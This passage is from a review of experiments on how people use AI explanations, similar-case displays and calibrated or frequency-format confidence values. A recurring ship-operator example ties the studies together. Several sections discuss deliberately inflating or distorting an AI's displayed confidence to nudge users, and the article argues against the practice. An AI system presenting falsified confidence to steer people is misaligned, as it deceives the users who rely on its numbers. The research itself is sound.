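| Rules | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Step-by-step changes | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the 9.5-point gain for prototypes, from a baseline of about 63%, was statistically significant (p = 0.032, 95% confidence interval about 1 to 18 points). When the researchers grouped the results by data set instead, LIME improved predictions on the income data by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). Two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so both results need repeating.

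Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people see them beside the input. Some participants also said that, in the forward test, they had trouble remembering what they had learned. If Hase and Bansal are right, seeing a similar past evening might help an operator judge how tonight's advice would change if the wind rose, without helping them predict the assistant's behavior next week. That may be good enough for a system that always shows its cases.

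Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. On the income data, prototypes had the lowest average rating, 4.2 out of 7, and LIME had the highest, 5.4. The combination also scored well, but it did not significantly improve predictions in either test. Across individual answers, ratings did not significantly predict whether a participant would be right, although the data do not rule out a modest relationship. A designer relying only on the ratings would probably have dropped the prototypes.

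### Teaching people where a model fails

Examples can also teach people to predict errors. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a training phase for people about to work with an AI system. They assumed that people decide whether to rely on the AI by recalling similar examples from their training, giving more weight to closer ones. If no example is similar enough, people fall back on their prior beliefs. Each example has a radius, the distance within which people apply its lesson. The software adds examples one at a time, choosing the example and radius that would most improve the decisions of a simulated learner who decides this way.

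This model of the learner closely resembles ICM, except that the case memory is in the person's head. In this model, people apply a lesson where it doesn't hold if the radius is too large, and learn almost nothing beyond the example itself if it is too small.

The experiment used questions about short Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For each of nine teaching examples, participants answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then saw two contrasting examples that showed where the lesson stopped applying. They finished by writing down the lesson. In the test, for each of 15 new questions, they either answered it themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first.

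Each of three groups had 50 participants. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the submitted and correct answers.

| Group | Overall score | When participants answered | When the AI answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen examples with contrasts | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Examples with LIME highlights | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| No teaching, but AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |

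Teaching made almost no difference to the overall score, but the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding. Taught participants were better at recognising questions they should answer themselves and worse at recognising those they should leave to the AI.

Half of the participants taught with contrasting examples wrote the right lessons, compared with 14 of the 50 who saw LIME highlights. Those who wrote the right lessons scored 62.8 overall, against 53.5 for the rest of their group. This gap may overstate the benefit of a correct lesson, because more careful workers would probably have written better lessons and given better answers anyway. Of the 25 who wrote the wrong lessons, 14 based them on the type of question or made them too broad or too narrow. One wrote that the AI was good at "people", when the relevant topic was musicians.

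In a separate simulation with images, four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, but Mozannar and colleagues assumed that the simulated learner learned every lesson and its radius perfectly. A later paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), found that training had no effect on accuracy when people answered exam-style questions with help from GPT-3.5, as they reached about 75% with or without it. The paper suggests that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed doubt already, which may have left less for training to add.

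### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent transfer tests mostly concern a model's outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict how an AI would classify a time series, using a heatmap that marked the supposedly important part. They saw the AI's answer after each prediction in training but not in the test. The researchers varied the heatmap's overlap with the part that really mattered, from 100% down to 55%. A similar design would suit ICM, with some participants seeing cases chosen by a good similarity function and others by a poor one.

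*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how well people predict a language model's answers to follow-up questions, before and after they read its explanation of an earlier answer. It also uses other language models as simulated participants. This would make large tests easier to run, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can make predictions without using the explanations. If a simulator can work out the model's answer from the question alone, its success is weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

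### When similar cases help people predict confidence

Cases help when they give people a concrete starting point and show which difference matters. Suppose an operator has seen four evenings:

| Evening | Wind | Bow thruster | Assistant's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m/s | Working | High |
| 2 | 8 m/s | Working | High |
| 3 | 16 m/s | Weak | Low |
| 4 | 17 m/s | Weak | Low |

Now the wind is 7 m/s and the thruster is weak. An operator who thinks wind lowers confidence will predict high confidence, while one who thinks the weak thruster lowers it will predict low confidence. The four evenings fit both theories, and ten more like them wouldn't help. One evening with a 16 m/s wind, a working thruster and high confidence would suggest that the thruster is responsible. CLUE and the contrasting examples in the teaching study both provide such comparisons. A list of the most similar cases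 may not, because those cases may all have the same wind and thruster fault.

People can also generalise from a feature that seems important to them but doesn't affect the model's performance. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after errors on "easy" tasks than after errors on harder ones. On the ship, an error on a calm evening might convince an operator that the assistant is useless in a storm. If a faulty position sensor caused the error, it is little evidence of how the assistant would perform in a storm.

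With ICM, the operator also has to guess which evenings the similarity function will select. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that finding the right rule is harder than applying it. Participants whose idea of an algorithm fully matched its true objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, but only 133 out of 1,250 had a close or complete match. Nearly all of those 133 had algorithms that the paper classes as available, compact and aligned. A similarity function that compares wind, waves and thruster load might be simple enough for operators to work out, but one learned by a neural network probably isn't.

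### What a bare probability leaves out

A probability alone doesn't show the operator why it is high or low. An operator who sees 92% one evening and 64% the next knows that something lowered the assistant's confidence, but has to work out the cause from the weather and the state of the ship. Over many evenings, they may find a pattern by building up their own memory of cases. A case-based explanation saves some of this work by showing which past evenings the system treats as similar.

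Calibrating the probability still doesn't give the reason for the model's confidence. With two possible answers, temperature scaling changes the scores but not their order, so an operator asked which of two evenings will get the higher score would give the same answer with either format. Calibration matters for judging how often the advice will be right, although people may learn from feedback to correct for an overconfident score. Experiments on decisions have tested whether they do.

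None of these studies compared softmax scores, calibrated probabilities and case-based explanations in a single transfer test. Such a test would need a group for each format and another that saw the same evenings without any confidence value. Researchers should ask participants about both the assistant's confidence and its accuracy. The test would also need more participants than most of the studies above. Le and colleagues calculated that they needed 26 to 29 people per group to detect the large difference between giving an explanation and giving none. Detecting a difference half that size between two useful formats would take about four times as many people, or more than 100 per format.

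## Experiments on decisions with raw, calibrated and frequency formats

In the ship example, where the threshold for leaving the desk is 91%, the choice between a raw score and a calibrated probability matters only if people believe the number they see and act on it. To test whether they do, researchers give people the same advice with different confidence displays and record their decisions.

### Fifteen skin images and four displays

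Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge 15 images of moles, three of which were melanomas. Participants first memorised five warning signs, such as asymmetry. For each image, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. They received no feedback. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images (80%).

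Each participant saw one of four displays, with about a dozen people per display. One group saw only the AI's answer. The second also saw the raw probability (82 in the paper's example), and the third saw the calibrated probability (72 for the same image). The fourth was told, as a calibrated frequency, that the AI would predict 72 of 100 similar samples to be benign and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

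Calibration lowered the AI's mean confidence on the 15 images from 0.88 to 0.80, the same as its accuracy. The evidence for better calibration is weak, though. The expected calibration error fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but Cao and colleagues measured it on only 50 images sorted into ten bands. With five images in a band and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 18 percentage points by chance. They also used these 50 images to choose among five calibration methods, which tends to make the chosen method look better than it is.

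The main results concern the 375 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 200 of them. If they were using the confidence display, they should have switched more often when the AI was more confident.

| Display | Did switching rise with the AI's confidence? | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | No (p = 0.62) | 8 of 18 |
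| Raw probability | No (p = 0.97) | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated probability | No (p = 0.80) | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequency | Yes (p < 0.001) | 12 of 21 |

Calibration by itself brought no significant benefit, and showing a lower number did not make people more cautious. In a further analysis, the calibrated probability was associated with more switching than no display (odds ratio 4.2, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 14.3), although the overall effect of the display was not significant (p = 0.10).

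Calibration may still be useful to the reader. In this experiment it changed the displayed value by only about 8 points on average, which Cao and colleagues suggest may have been too little to affect behaviour. With a dozen people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The drop from 97% to 80% in the ship example would be easier to notice.

With the frequency display, switching did follow the AI's confidence, but people accepted wrong advice about as often as with the other displays (p = 0.72 for the difference among the four). People who follow the AI's confidence closely will still be misled when it is confident and wrong. For example, the AI called one melanoma benign with a raw confidence of 94%, or about 85% after calibration. Before seeing the AI's answer, 86% of participants recognised the melanoma as cancer, but only 46% still did afterwards.

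The frequency display had a clearer advantage when the AI agreed with a participant's wrong answer. Confidence in the wrong answer rose by 13 points among people who saw no confidence value and by 10 points among those who saw the raw probability, but fell by 2.5 points among those who saw the frequency display. This matters on a ship, because an operator who already believes it is safe to leave is unlikely to look for reasons to stay once the assistant agrees.

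Participants didn't notice any advantage themselves. They rated their understanding of the three confidence displays at 3.3, 3.8 and 3.5 out of 5, and the differences were not significant.

### What the frequency display counted

The frequency display also contained different information. Cao and colleagues calculated its two counts from the calibrated confidence q:

number predicted benign = 100 × q

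number correctly predicted benign = 100 × q²

These formulas describe an AI that picks its answer at random, calling 72 of 100 such images benign because each has a 72% chance of being benign. An ordinary classifier always picks the more likely answer, so it would call all 100 images benign and be right about 72 times.

Dividing 51 by 72 gives roughly the right confidence, but a hurried reader may compare the 51 with the 100 instead and conclude that the AI is little better than a coin toss. Squaring also stretches the differences between images:

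| Calibrated probability | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 75 | 56 |
| 90% | 90 | 81 |

Between the first row and the last, the probability rises by 30 points and the second count by 45. This larger difference might explain why, only with this display, people switched more often when the AI's confidence was higher. The second count is also always lower than the probability, which might explain why people didn't become more confident when the AI agreed with them.

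The frequency result also needs some statistical caution, because it rests on 103 disagreements from about 13 people and the analysis appears to treat the disagreements as independent. If two or three people responded strongly to the counts, the p-value overstates the evidence. A larger experiment should compare "72% likely to be correct" with "correct in 72 of 100 images like this", so that only the wording differs.

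### Why counts might be easier to understand

Cao and colleagues chose a frequency format partly because of a well-known 1995 paper, *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. In it, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that people reason better about chances when given counts instead of probabilities. The argument applies best to problems that require combining several pieces of information.

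Suppose a ship drifts in 5% of quarter-hours. An alarm sounds in 80% of the quarter-hours with a drift and in 10% of those without. If the alarm sounds now, how likely is a drift? Many people would answer something near 80%. The correct calculation is:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.30

The same information is easier to use as counts. In 1,000 quarter-hours, the ship drifts in 50, and the alarm sounds in 40 of those 50. It also sounds in 95 of the 950 quarter-hours without a drift. So the alarm sounds 135 times, and 40 of those alarms are genuine. The counts already reflect how rare drifts are, so the reader only has to compare 40 with 135.

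A calibrated confidence value doesn't pose this kind of problem because the 30% is already the answer. Rewriting it as "30 in 100" saves the reader no calculation. The 1995 argument therefore gives little reason to expect that changing "80% likely to be correct" to "correct in 8 of 10 cases like this" would help.

A count could still help readers interpret the number, because the phrase "cases like this" shows that it refers to a group of outputs. Readers might interpret "AI confidence: 80" in many ways, including as a rating of certainty on the software's own scale. A percentage with the same explanation might work just as well.

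Counts out of ten also lose precision. "Correct in 9 of 10 cases" covers everything from 85% to 95% after rounding, so an operator who needs at least 91% can't tell whether to leave. Counts out of 100 avoid this problem.

### An earlier experiment with counts

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) used a frequency statement in an experiment with 72 people. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, with feedback on each. Half the participants saw a statement that the model was correct a certain number of times out of 10 on similar individuals. The researchers had checked that the model's probabilities matched its results.

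In half of the groups, participants saw the AI's answer after giving their own and could switch to it. In the others, they decided whether to hand the case over to the AI before seeing its answer. In both settings, people relied on the AI more when they saw its confidence (p = 0.035), mainly when that confidence was above 80%. Participants who didn't see the confidence relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level.

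Final accuracy did not improve significantly. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same cases were hard for both. When the AI's confidence was low, people were no better than the AI, so overruling it didn't help. When its confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so the display had few errors to prevent.

The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the AI. These participants knew they had this extra information, but it made no significant difference to how they used the AI. With only nine people in each of the eight groups, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

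The skin-image study partly counters this explanation. Most participants initially gave the right answer on two of the AI's three errors, but they still followed its wrong advice. A confidence value can improve decisions only if the AI's confidence is low in some cases where the reader's judgment is better than the AI's. On the misclassified melanoma, the participants' judgment was better, but the AI's confidence was high.

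Neither study shows that counts work better than percentages. Zhang and colleagues had no group that saw a percentage, and the count in the skin-image study carried different information. Together, the studies suggest that people will adjust how much they rely on the AI in response to a well-explained count, but that this is not enough to make them more accurate.

### Probabilities that people don't use

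Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested percentages on harder problems in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 100 people each attempted ten visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a pattern. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without the AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those who saw the AI's answer with its probability for every option solved 60.5%. That was the highest score, but the four groups with AI support did not differ significantly (53.5% to 60.5%).

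In another experiment, 80 people answered questions from a law-school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. Both groups would have done better by accepting every answer, because the AI was right 60% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how much information people left unused in the puzzle experiment. They took the answers from the group that saw probabilities and applied a rule that accepted the AI's answer if the gap between its two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the participant's. This got 69.5% correct, nine points more than the participants achieved with the same probabilities. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it may do less well on new puzzles. But the result suggests that the difficulty lay partly in using the probabilities, not only in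 their quality.

Participants still liked the display. On the visual puzzles, they rated its clarity 4.4 out of 5, significantly higher than the two kinds of explanation in the same experiment, which scored 3.5 and 3.4.

Choosing puzzles in this way also affects calibration. If an AI averages 80% confidence on ordinary puzzles and is right on 80% of them, it will usually be overconfident on a selection where it is right only 60% of the time. People in such an experiment may have good reason to ignore its confidence scores.

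### Correcting for how probabilities feel

A person can read a probability correctly and still give it too little or too much weight in a decision. Prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes this with a weighting function. For a stated probability p, the weight is:

weight = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1 ÷ γ)

γ (gamma) sets the strength of the distortion, and a γ of 1 means no distortion. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, a value that other researchers had fitted to people in the United States. For a stated 90%, 0.9^0.71 is 0.928 and 0.1^0.71 is 0.195. These add up to 1.123, and raising that to the power of 1 ÷ 0.71 gives 1.177. Dividing 0.928 by 1.177 gives 0.79, so a stated 90% feels like about 79%.

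| Stated probability | Felt as |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 75% | 64% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

Nizri and colleagues tried to cancel this distortion by applying the function's inverse. To make a true 90% feel like 90%, the display has to show about 97%, but the approximate formula in their paper gives 99.8%. If the experiment used that formula as printed, participants saw forecasts that would be wrong one time in ten presented as almost certain.

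They tested five versions of the number in two experiments. In the rain task, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw a forecast and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, then learned whether it had rained. In the loan task, 175 people acted as bank officers. They read about a borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then change their rating. Good loan decisions earned a small bonus. Everyone judged 20 cases and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

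| Version | Number on the screen |
|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | The neural network's own output |
| Calibrated | That output after isotonic regression |
| Calibrated and corrected | The calibrated value, adjusted for felt probability |
| Uncalibrated and corrected | The network's own output, with the same adjustment |
| Random | Like the third version, but with outcomes chosen at random |

Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 in the rain task and from 0.064 to 0.006 in the loan task. These figures come from large data sets, unlike those for the skin images, so the improvement is well established.

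Stated trust did not differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes. To measure behaviour, the researchers calculated the correlation between each participant's ratings and the model's predictions. This correlation was about the same for the calibrated and uncalibrated versions, but higher for the version that was both calibrated and corrected. The difference was significant against every other version in both tasks, except the uncalibrated and corrected version in the loan task.

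A participant who sees 20 outcomes has little chance of noticing a calibration error of 9 points. If a forecaster makes five forecasts at 90% and four come true, the forecaster might be perfectly calibrated or somewhat overconfident. It is therefore unsurprising that results did not differ between the first two versions, and the main lesson for designers is that users won't detect an error of this size on their own.

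The higher correlation is harder to interpret. The correction pushes high values up and low values down, so the displayed numbers are further apart. People may respond more consistently to 97% and 3% than to 90% and 10%, whether or not prospect theory explains why. The random version was meant to rule out an effect of the numbers alone, and its correlation was lower. But those participants also saw the forecasts fail repeatedly, which would have given them a reason to ignore any numbers.

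Correlation doesn't measure the quality of decisions either. Someone who would lose a large deposit if it rained might sensibly cancel whenever the chance of rain is above 30%. Their ratings would be the same at 40% and 95%, so they would correlate less with the forecast than the ratings of someone who becomes steadily more inclined to cancel, but their decisions could be better. The loan task paid bonuses for good decisions, but the paper gives only the average bonus, $0.31, without comparing the five versions, so it isn't known whether the correction helped anyone choose better loans.

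### Deliberately overconfident advice

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had earlier gone further by choosing the confidence display that would make people's final answers most accurate. Their participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, or judged whether an online comment was sarcastic or whether a person had a high income. They moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and confidence, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then adjust the pointer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated, with an error of 0.074.

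People moved the pointer after only about half of the advice. The researchers trained two small neural networks on these data, one to predict whether a person would respond to the advice and the other to predict by how much. They then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would give the best final answers from these simulated people:

displayed confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(α × L + β)))

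Here L is the log-odds of p, the original confidence in the recommended answer, or the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). With α at 1 and β at 0, the confidence doesn't change. Raising β to 1 would turn a confidence of 60% into 80%, and 80% into 92%. The recommended answer stays the same. The fitted β was large, so even doubtful advice appeared fairly confident.

They tested the result on new participants, 50 for each task, who saw either the original or the inflated advice. People changed their answers more often with inflated advice, and their accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. British participants' final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The gain in accuracy was significant across the combined American and British data (p = 0.009).

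The gains were larger where the advice was better. For paintings, people were right 64% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 90% of the time. Almost anything that makes people follow such advice more often will improve their answers, even an overstated confidence value. If an experienced operator were right more often than the assistant, following the assistant more often would make decisions worse. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their advice was generally more accurate than the people receiving it, and that they did not test experts.

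Their participants also received no feedback on individual answers. The researchers assumed that people would keep responding to inflated numbers in the same way, and said future work should examine how people adapt.

Later studies address different parts of this argument. Cao and colleagues suggest the argument may explain their result, because calibrating a number without considering its reader may not be enough. Nizri and colleagues start from a calibrated probability and adjust it with a general theory of choice instead of a model fitted to the task. Testing for adaptation required an experiment with feedback.

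### Learning what the numbers mean

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to reinterpret a misleading confidence value. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI judged most numerous and how confident it was, and then said whether the AI was right. Because there were equally many dots of each colour, participants could only succeed by learning what the confidence value meant. They got feedback after each of 50 trials, and the AI was right half the time.

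Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence signal. The cut-off in the table is the confidence at which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Signal | Cut-off | Correct in trials 1–10 | Correct in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence means probably wrong) | 50% | 42% | 69% |

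By the end of the experiment, participants did as well with an overconfident or underconfident AI as with the standard one. At first, those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with an equation:

log-odds that the AI seems right = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of its stated confidence

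Trust raises or lowers the whole scale, and sensitivity determines how much a change in the stated confidence matters. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the person's surprise at the outcome. For the overconfident AI, trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and sensitivity rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. People learned to ignore moderate confidence and rely on high confidence. At first they took a stated 60% to mean about a 70% chance of being right, but after 50 trials they took it to mean only 32%. They took a stated 80% to mean about 80% at first and 88% later.

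The reversed signal was much harder to learn to use. In that group, 44% of participants didn't get above 60% correct in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Most of them stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but never learned to treat it as a bad one. Ordinary overconfidence keeps the order of the outputs, so people can adjust by moving their cut-off. A faulty sensor that reversed the order, making an assistant most confident when it is most likely to be wrong, would be far more dangerous.

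The experiment made learning unusually easy. The confidence values separated right and wrong answers so well that a perfect learner could score 97%. Participants also saw about 25 errors in nine minutes, while an operator whose assistant is right 95% of the time would need about 500 pieces of advice to see as many. The errors that matter most, in storms or with a failing thruster, might be too rare to learn from. Unlike an operator, participants had no knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's.

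Li and Steyvers note that if people can recalibrate in their heads, designers may be able to accept some miscalibration in return for other benefits, such as accuracy. This argument is reasonable for a system that people use many times a day with quick feedback, but weak for a home skin check, where the user may see few cases and never find out whether the model was right.

### Whether a designer should inflate the number

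A confidence value of 97% is false if the advice is right 90% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't currently suitable for practical use. But elsewhere in the paper, they argue that designers could use such a method if they had an accurate model of how people respond.

The argument for inflating the displayed confidence is that a display exists to help people decide. If someone shown a true 90% acts as though it were 79%, they are underestimating how good the advice is, even though the number is accurate. Showing 97% might bring their decision closer to the one they would make if they weighed the evidence properly. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare this to a nudge. A designer could also fit their method to penalise a missed drift more heavily than a needless stay, and in some circumstances it would lower the displayed confidence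 instead of raising it.

But people use a displayed probability in several ways, and inflating it helps with at most one. An operator who knows the 91% rule will compare the displayed number directly with 91%. The felt-probability correction shows a true 85% as about 94%, so this operator would leave when they should stay. The correction is most likely to mislead people who read probabilities correctly. They may be a large group among professionals, and a national average such as 0.71 is a poor guide to any one of them.

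Underweighting a high probability isn't always a mistake, either. The weights in prospect theory come from people's choices, so a person can know that 90% means nine times in ten and still hesitate. On a ship, the operator may hesitate because they reasonably judge a missed drift to be much worse than a wasted quarter of an hour. Inflating the number would then override their judgement about risk without correcting any misunderstanding.

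Feedback could also undo the benefit. In *Learning to Trust*, people who saw the results of overconfident advice soon discounted it. A designer who relied on inflated confidence values would have to inflate them further as users adapted. If a software update later restored the uninflated values, experienced users would discount those too, and might ignore good advice until they had relearned the scale.

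The gains from inflating probabilities come from short experiments in which people received no feedback, the advice was usually better than their own answers, and all errors counted the same. None of these conditions holds on the ship, so the objection to misleading the operator is the stronger argument there. Designers can help people act on a probability without falsifying it. If they know how serious each kind of error is, the screen can show the calibrated 85% beside the 91% needed to leave. This might provide some of the benefit that Cohen and colleagues got from their rule, and an operator who disagrees with the threshold can still see the true number and choose differently.

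## Experiments that compare similar cases with probabilities

Checking whether past evenings resemble tonight takes time and some knowledge of ships and weather. People can read a confidence value in a moment, but it gives them nothing to check. Several research groups have tested how people handle each kind of support, either by offering both in the same task or by comparing similar cases with other explanations.

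### Seven skin diagnoses and four kinds of support

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, directly compared similar cases with probabilities. They trained a neural network to sort close-up images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign. It classified 80.3% of test images correctly, or 77.7% if every diagnosis is weighted equally.

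The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. They worked online through batches of 28 images, four of each diagnosis. They diagnosed each image first without support, then again after seeing one of four kinds of support.

| Support | What the clinician saw | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
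| Class probabilities | The network's softmax score for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 s |
| Malignancy probability | One figure, such as 84% | No improvement | 5.2 s |
| Similar images | The four closest images on file for each diagnosis | No improvement | 16.5 s |
| Crowd's answers | How often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 s |

The gain from class probabilities is large (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 15.2 percentage points), but it doesn't show that clinicians knew when to follow the network. Each batch had equal numbers of every diagnosis, so someone who always copied the network's top answer would have been right about 77.7% of the time. The clinicians did no better than that, although they didn't always copy it. They switched more often when the network gave its own answer a much higher probability than theirs, and they usually kept a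 diagnosis that contradicted the network only if the network ranked it second or third.

When Tschandl and colleagues pooled several people's answers with the network's probabilities, accuracy reached 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the network alone. The clinicians presumably knew things that the network missed.

The single malignancy probability was a poor match for the task because only the exact diagnosis counted. A value of 84% means that a lesion is probably malignant, but it doesn't distinguish a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl and colleagues think such a figure might suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. The ship operator's choice between staying and leaving is also a yes-or-no decision, so the failure of a single probability in the skin test is not a reason to avoid showing one on a ship.

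The least experienced clinicians changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for experts. With class probabilities, experts gained about 13 points on images where they had been unsure and nothing on images where they had been confident and were usually right already. Confidence was measured by how quickly they answered.

### Why the similar images did not help

One reason is that the similar images took more effort to use. Clinicians took more than three times as long with them as with the class probabilities. They enlarged few of the thumbnails, and fewer as the test went on. Weerts and colleagues simulated a fraud analyst who weighed every similar case exactly, whereas these clinicians largely stopped looking at the similar images.

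The choice of images may have mattered as much. Suppose the ship's screen has room for six past evenings. For a doubtful night, the ship held position on four of the six most similar evenings and drifted on the other two. For a settled night, it held position on all six. The software could use any of three methods to choose which evenings to show.

| Rule for choosing the evenings | Doubtful night | Settled night |
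|---|---|---|
| Nearest, whatever the outcome | 4 held, 2 drifted | 6 held |
| Only evenings that agree with the advice | 6 held | 6 held |
| Equal numbers of each outcome | 3 held, 3 drifted | 3 held, 3 drifted |

ICM selects the nearest evenings regardless of their outcome, so its count changes with the situation. With either of the other rules, the count is the same every night, so the operator can learn something only by judging how closely each evening resembles tonight.

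Tschandl and colleagues always showed clinicians four images of every diagnosis, 28 in all, and the clinicians had to judge by eye which group was the best match. Class probabilities made that comparison unnecessary by giving a number for each diagnosis. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against asking busy clinicians to compare 28 small pictures, but weak evidence against giving them a statement such as "16 of the 20 most similar lesions were benign". Tschandl and colleagues say that another form of image retrieval might still help.

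### When the probabilities were wrong

In a further test with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues corrupted some of the advice. When the network gave the highest probability to the correct diagnosis, they swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the normal probabilities and fell by 6.3 with the corrupted ones. Clinicians at every level of experience were vulnerable, including those with more than ten years of practice.

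This test used only class probabilities, so it can't show whether similar images would have kept anyone from being misled. They might have, because swapping the probabilities would leave the images unchanged. A clinician told that a harmless mole was a melanoma could have seen that the stored images of melanomas looked different.

When a network misreads a lesion by itself, the error is harder to catch, because in this study the same network produced the probabilities and measured the similarity between images. If it overlooks the feature that distinguishes two diagnoses, it will give the wrong answer a high score and also retrieve images that match in everything except that feature, so the images won't reveal the error. On a ship, a similarity function built on the prediction network's internal features would have this weakness, but one based directly on wind, waves and thruster load might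 not.

### Similar images beside a confidence score

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment that showed similar cases alongside a softmax score. The 320 participants, who had no special expertise, saw an image, a network's label for it and the label's softmax score, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw only this information, another also saw the three most similar training images with the same label, and three other groups also saw heatmaps that marked supposedly important parts of the image.

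Half of the participants worked with photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects. The other half worked with photographs of 120 dog breeds.

| Images | Score only | Score and three similar images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72.4% correct | 76.1% correct |
| Dog breeds | 61.7% correct | 57.2% correct |

The drop on dog breeds was statistically significant (p < 0.024). On ImageNet, the similar images significantly outperformed two of the three heatmaps, but the paper does not report a significant advantage over the score alone.

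Before each question, every participant also saw a short definition of the label and three typical images of it. The "score only" group therefore had examples too, so the experiment tests the benefit of adding images chosen for their similarity to the image in the question.

The mix of images explains much of the drop on dogs. A third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third belonged to adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. Two-thirds of the advice was therefore wrong, which puts any display that makes people more willing to agree at a disadvantage. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also estimated accuracy on ordinary dog photographs, weighting easy and hard images by how often they occur. By this estimate, people who saw similar images did best, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepted every label with a score of at least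 0.50 reached 81.1%, and people who saw only the score did worse than the rule.

The harm came from the adversarial dog images. If the network mistook a mountain dog for a Gordon setter, the screen showed three Gordon setters. Most people can't tell the two breeds apart, so the pictures seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

On ImageNet, the same kind of display often exposed mistakes. For example, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the most similar stored images of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, a difference non-experts could see. Similar images also helped people accept correct labels that had low scores. The low score for a photograph of a partly hidden African hunting dog was a reason to reject the label, but close-ups of other African hunting dogs allowed people to confirm it.

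Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%, almost the same as the general public. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but knowing how a nearest-neighbour search works plausibly adds little when the task is to recognise an animal such as a lorikeet.

### Cases that only support the advice

The similar images in that experiment all carried the predicted label. This encourages people to check whether the input looks like the examples, and it usually will, because that likeness led the network to choose the label. It would be more useful to check whether the input looks even more like something else, but people can't do that with examples from only one class.

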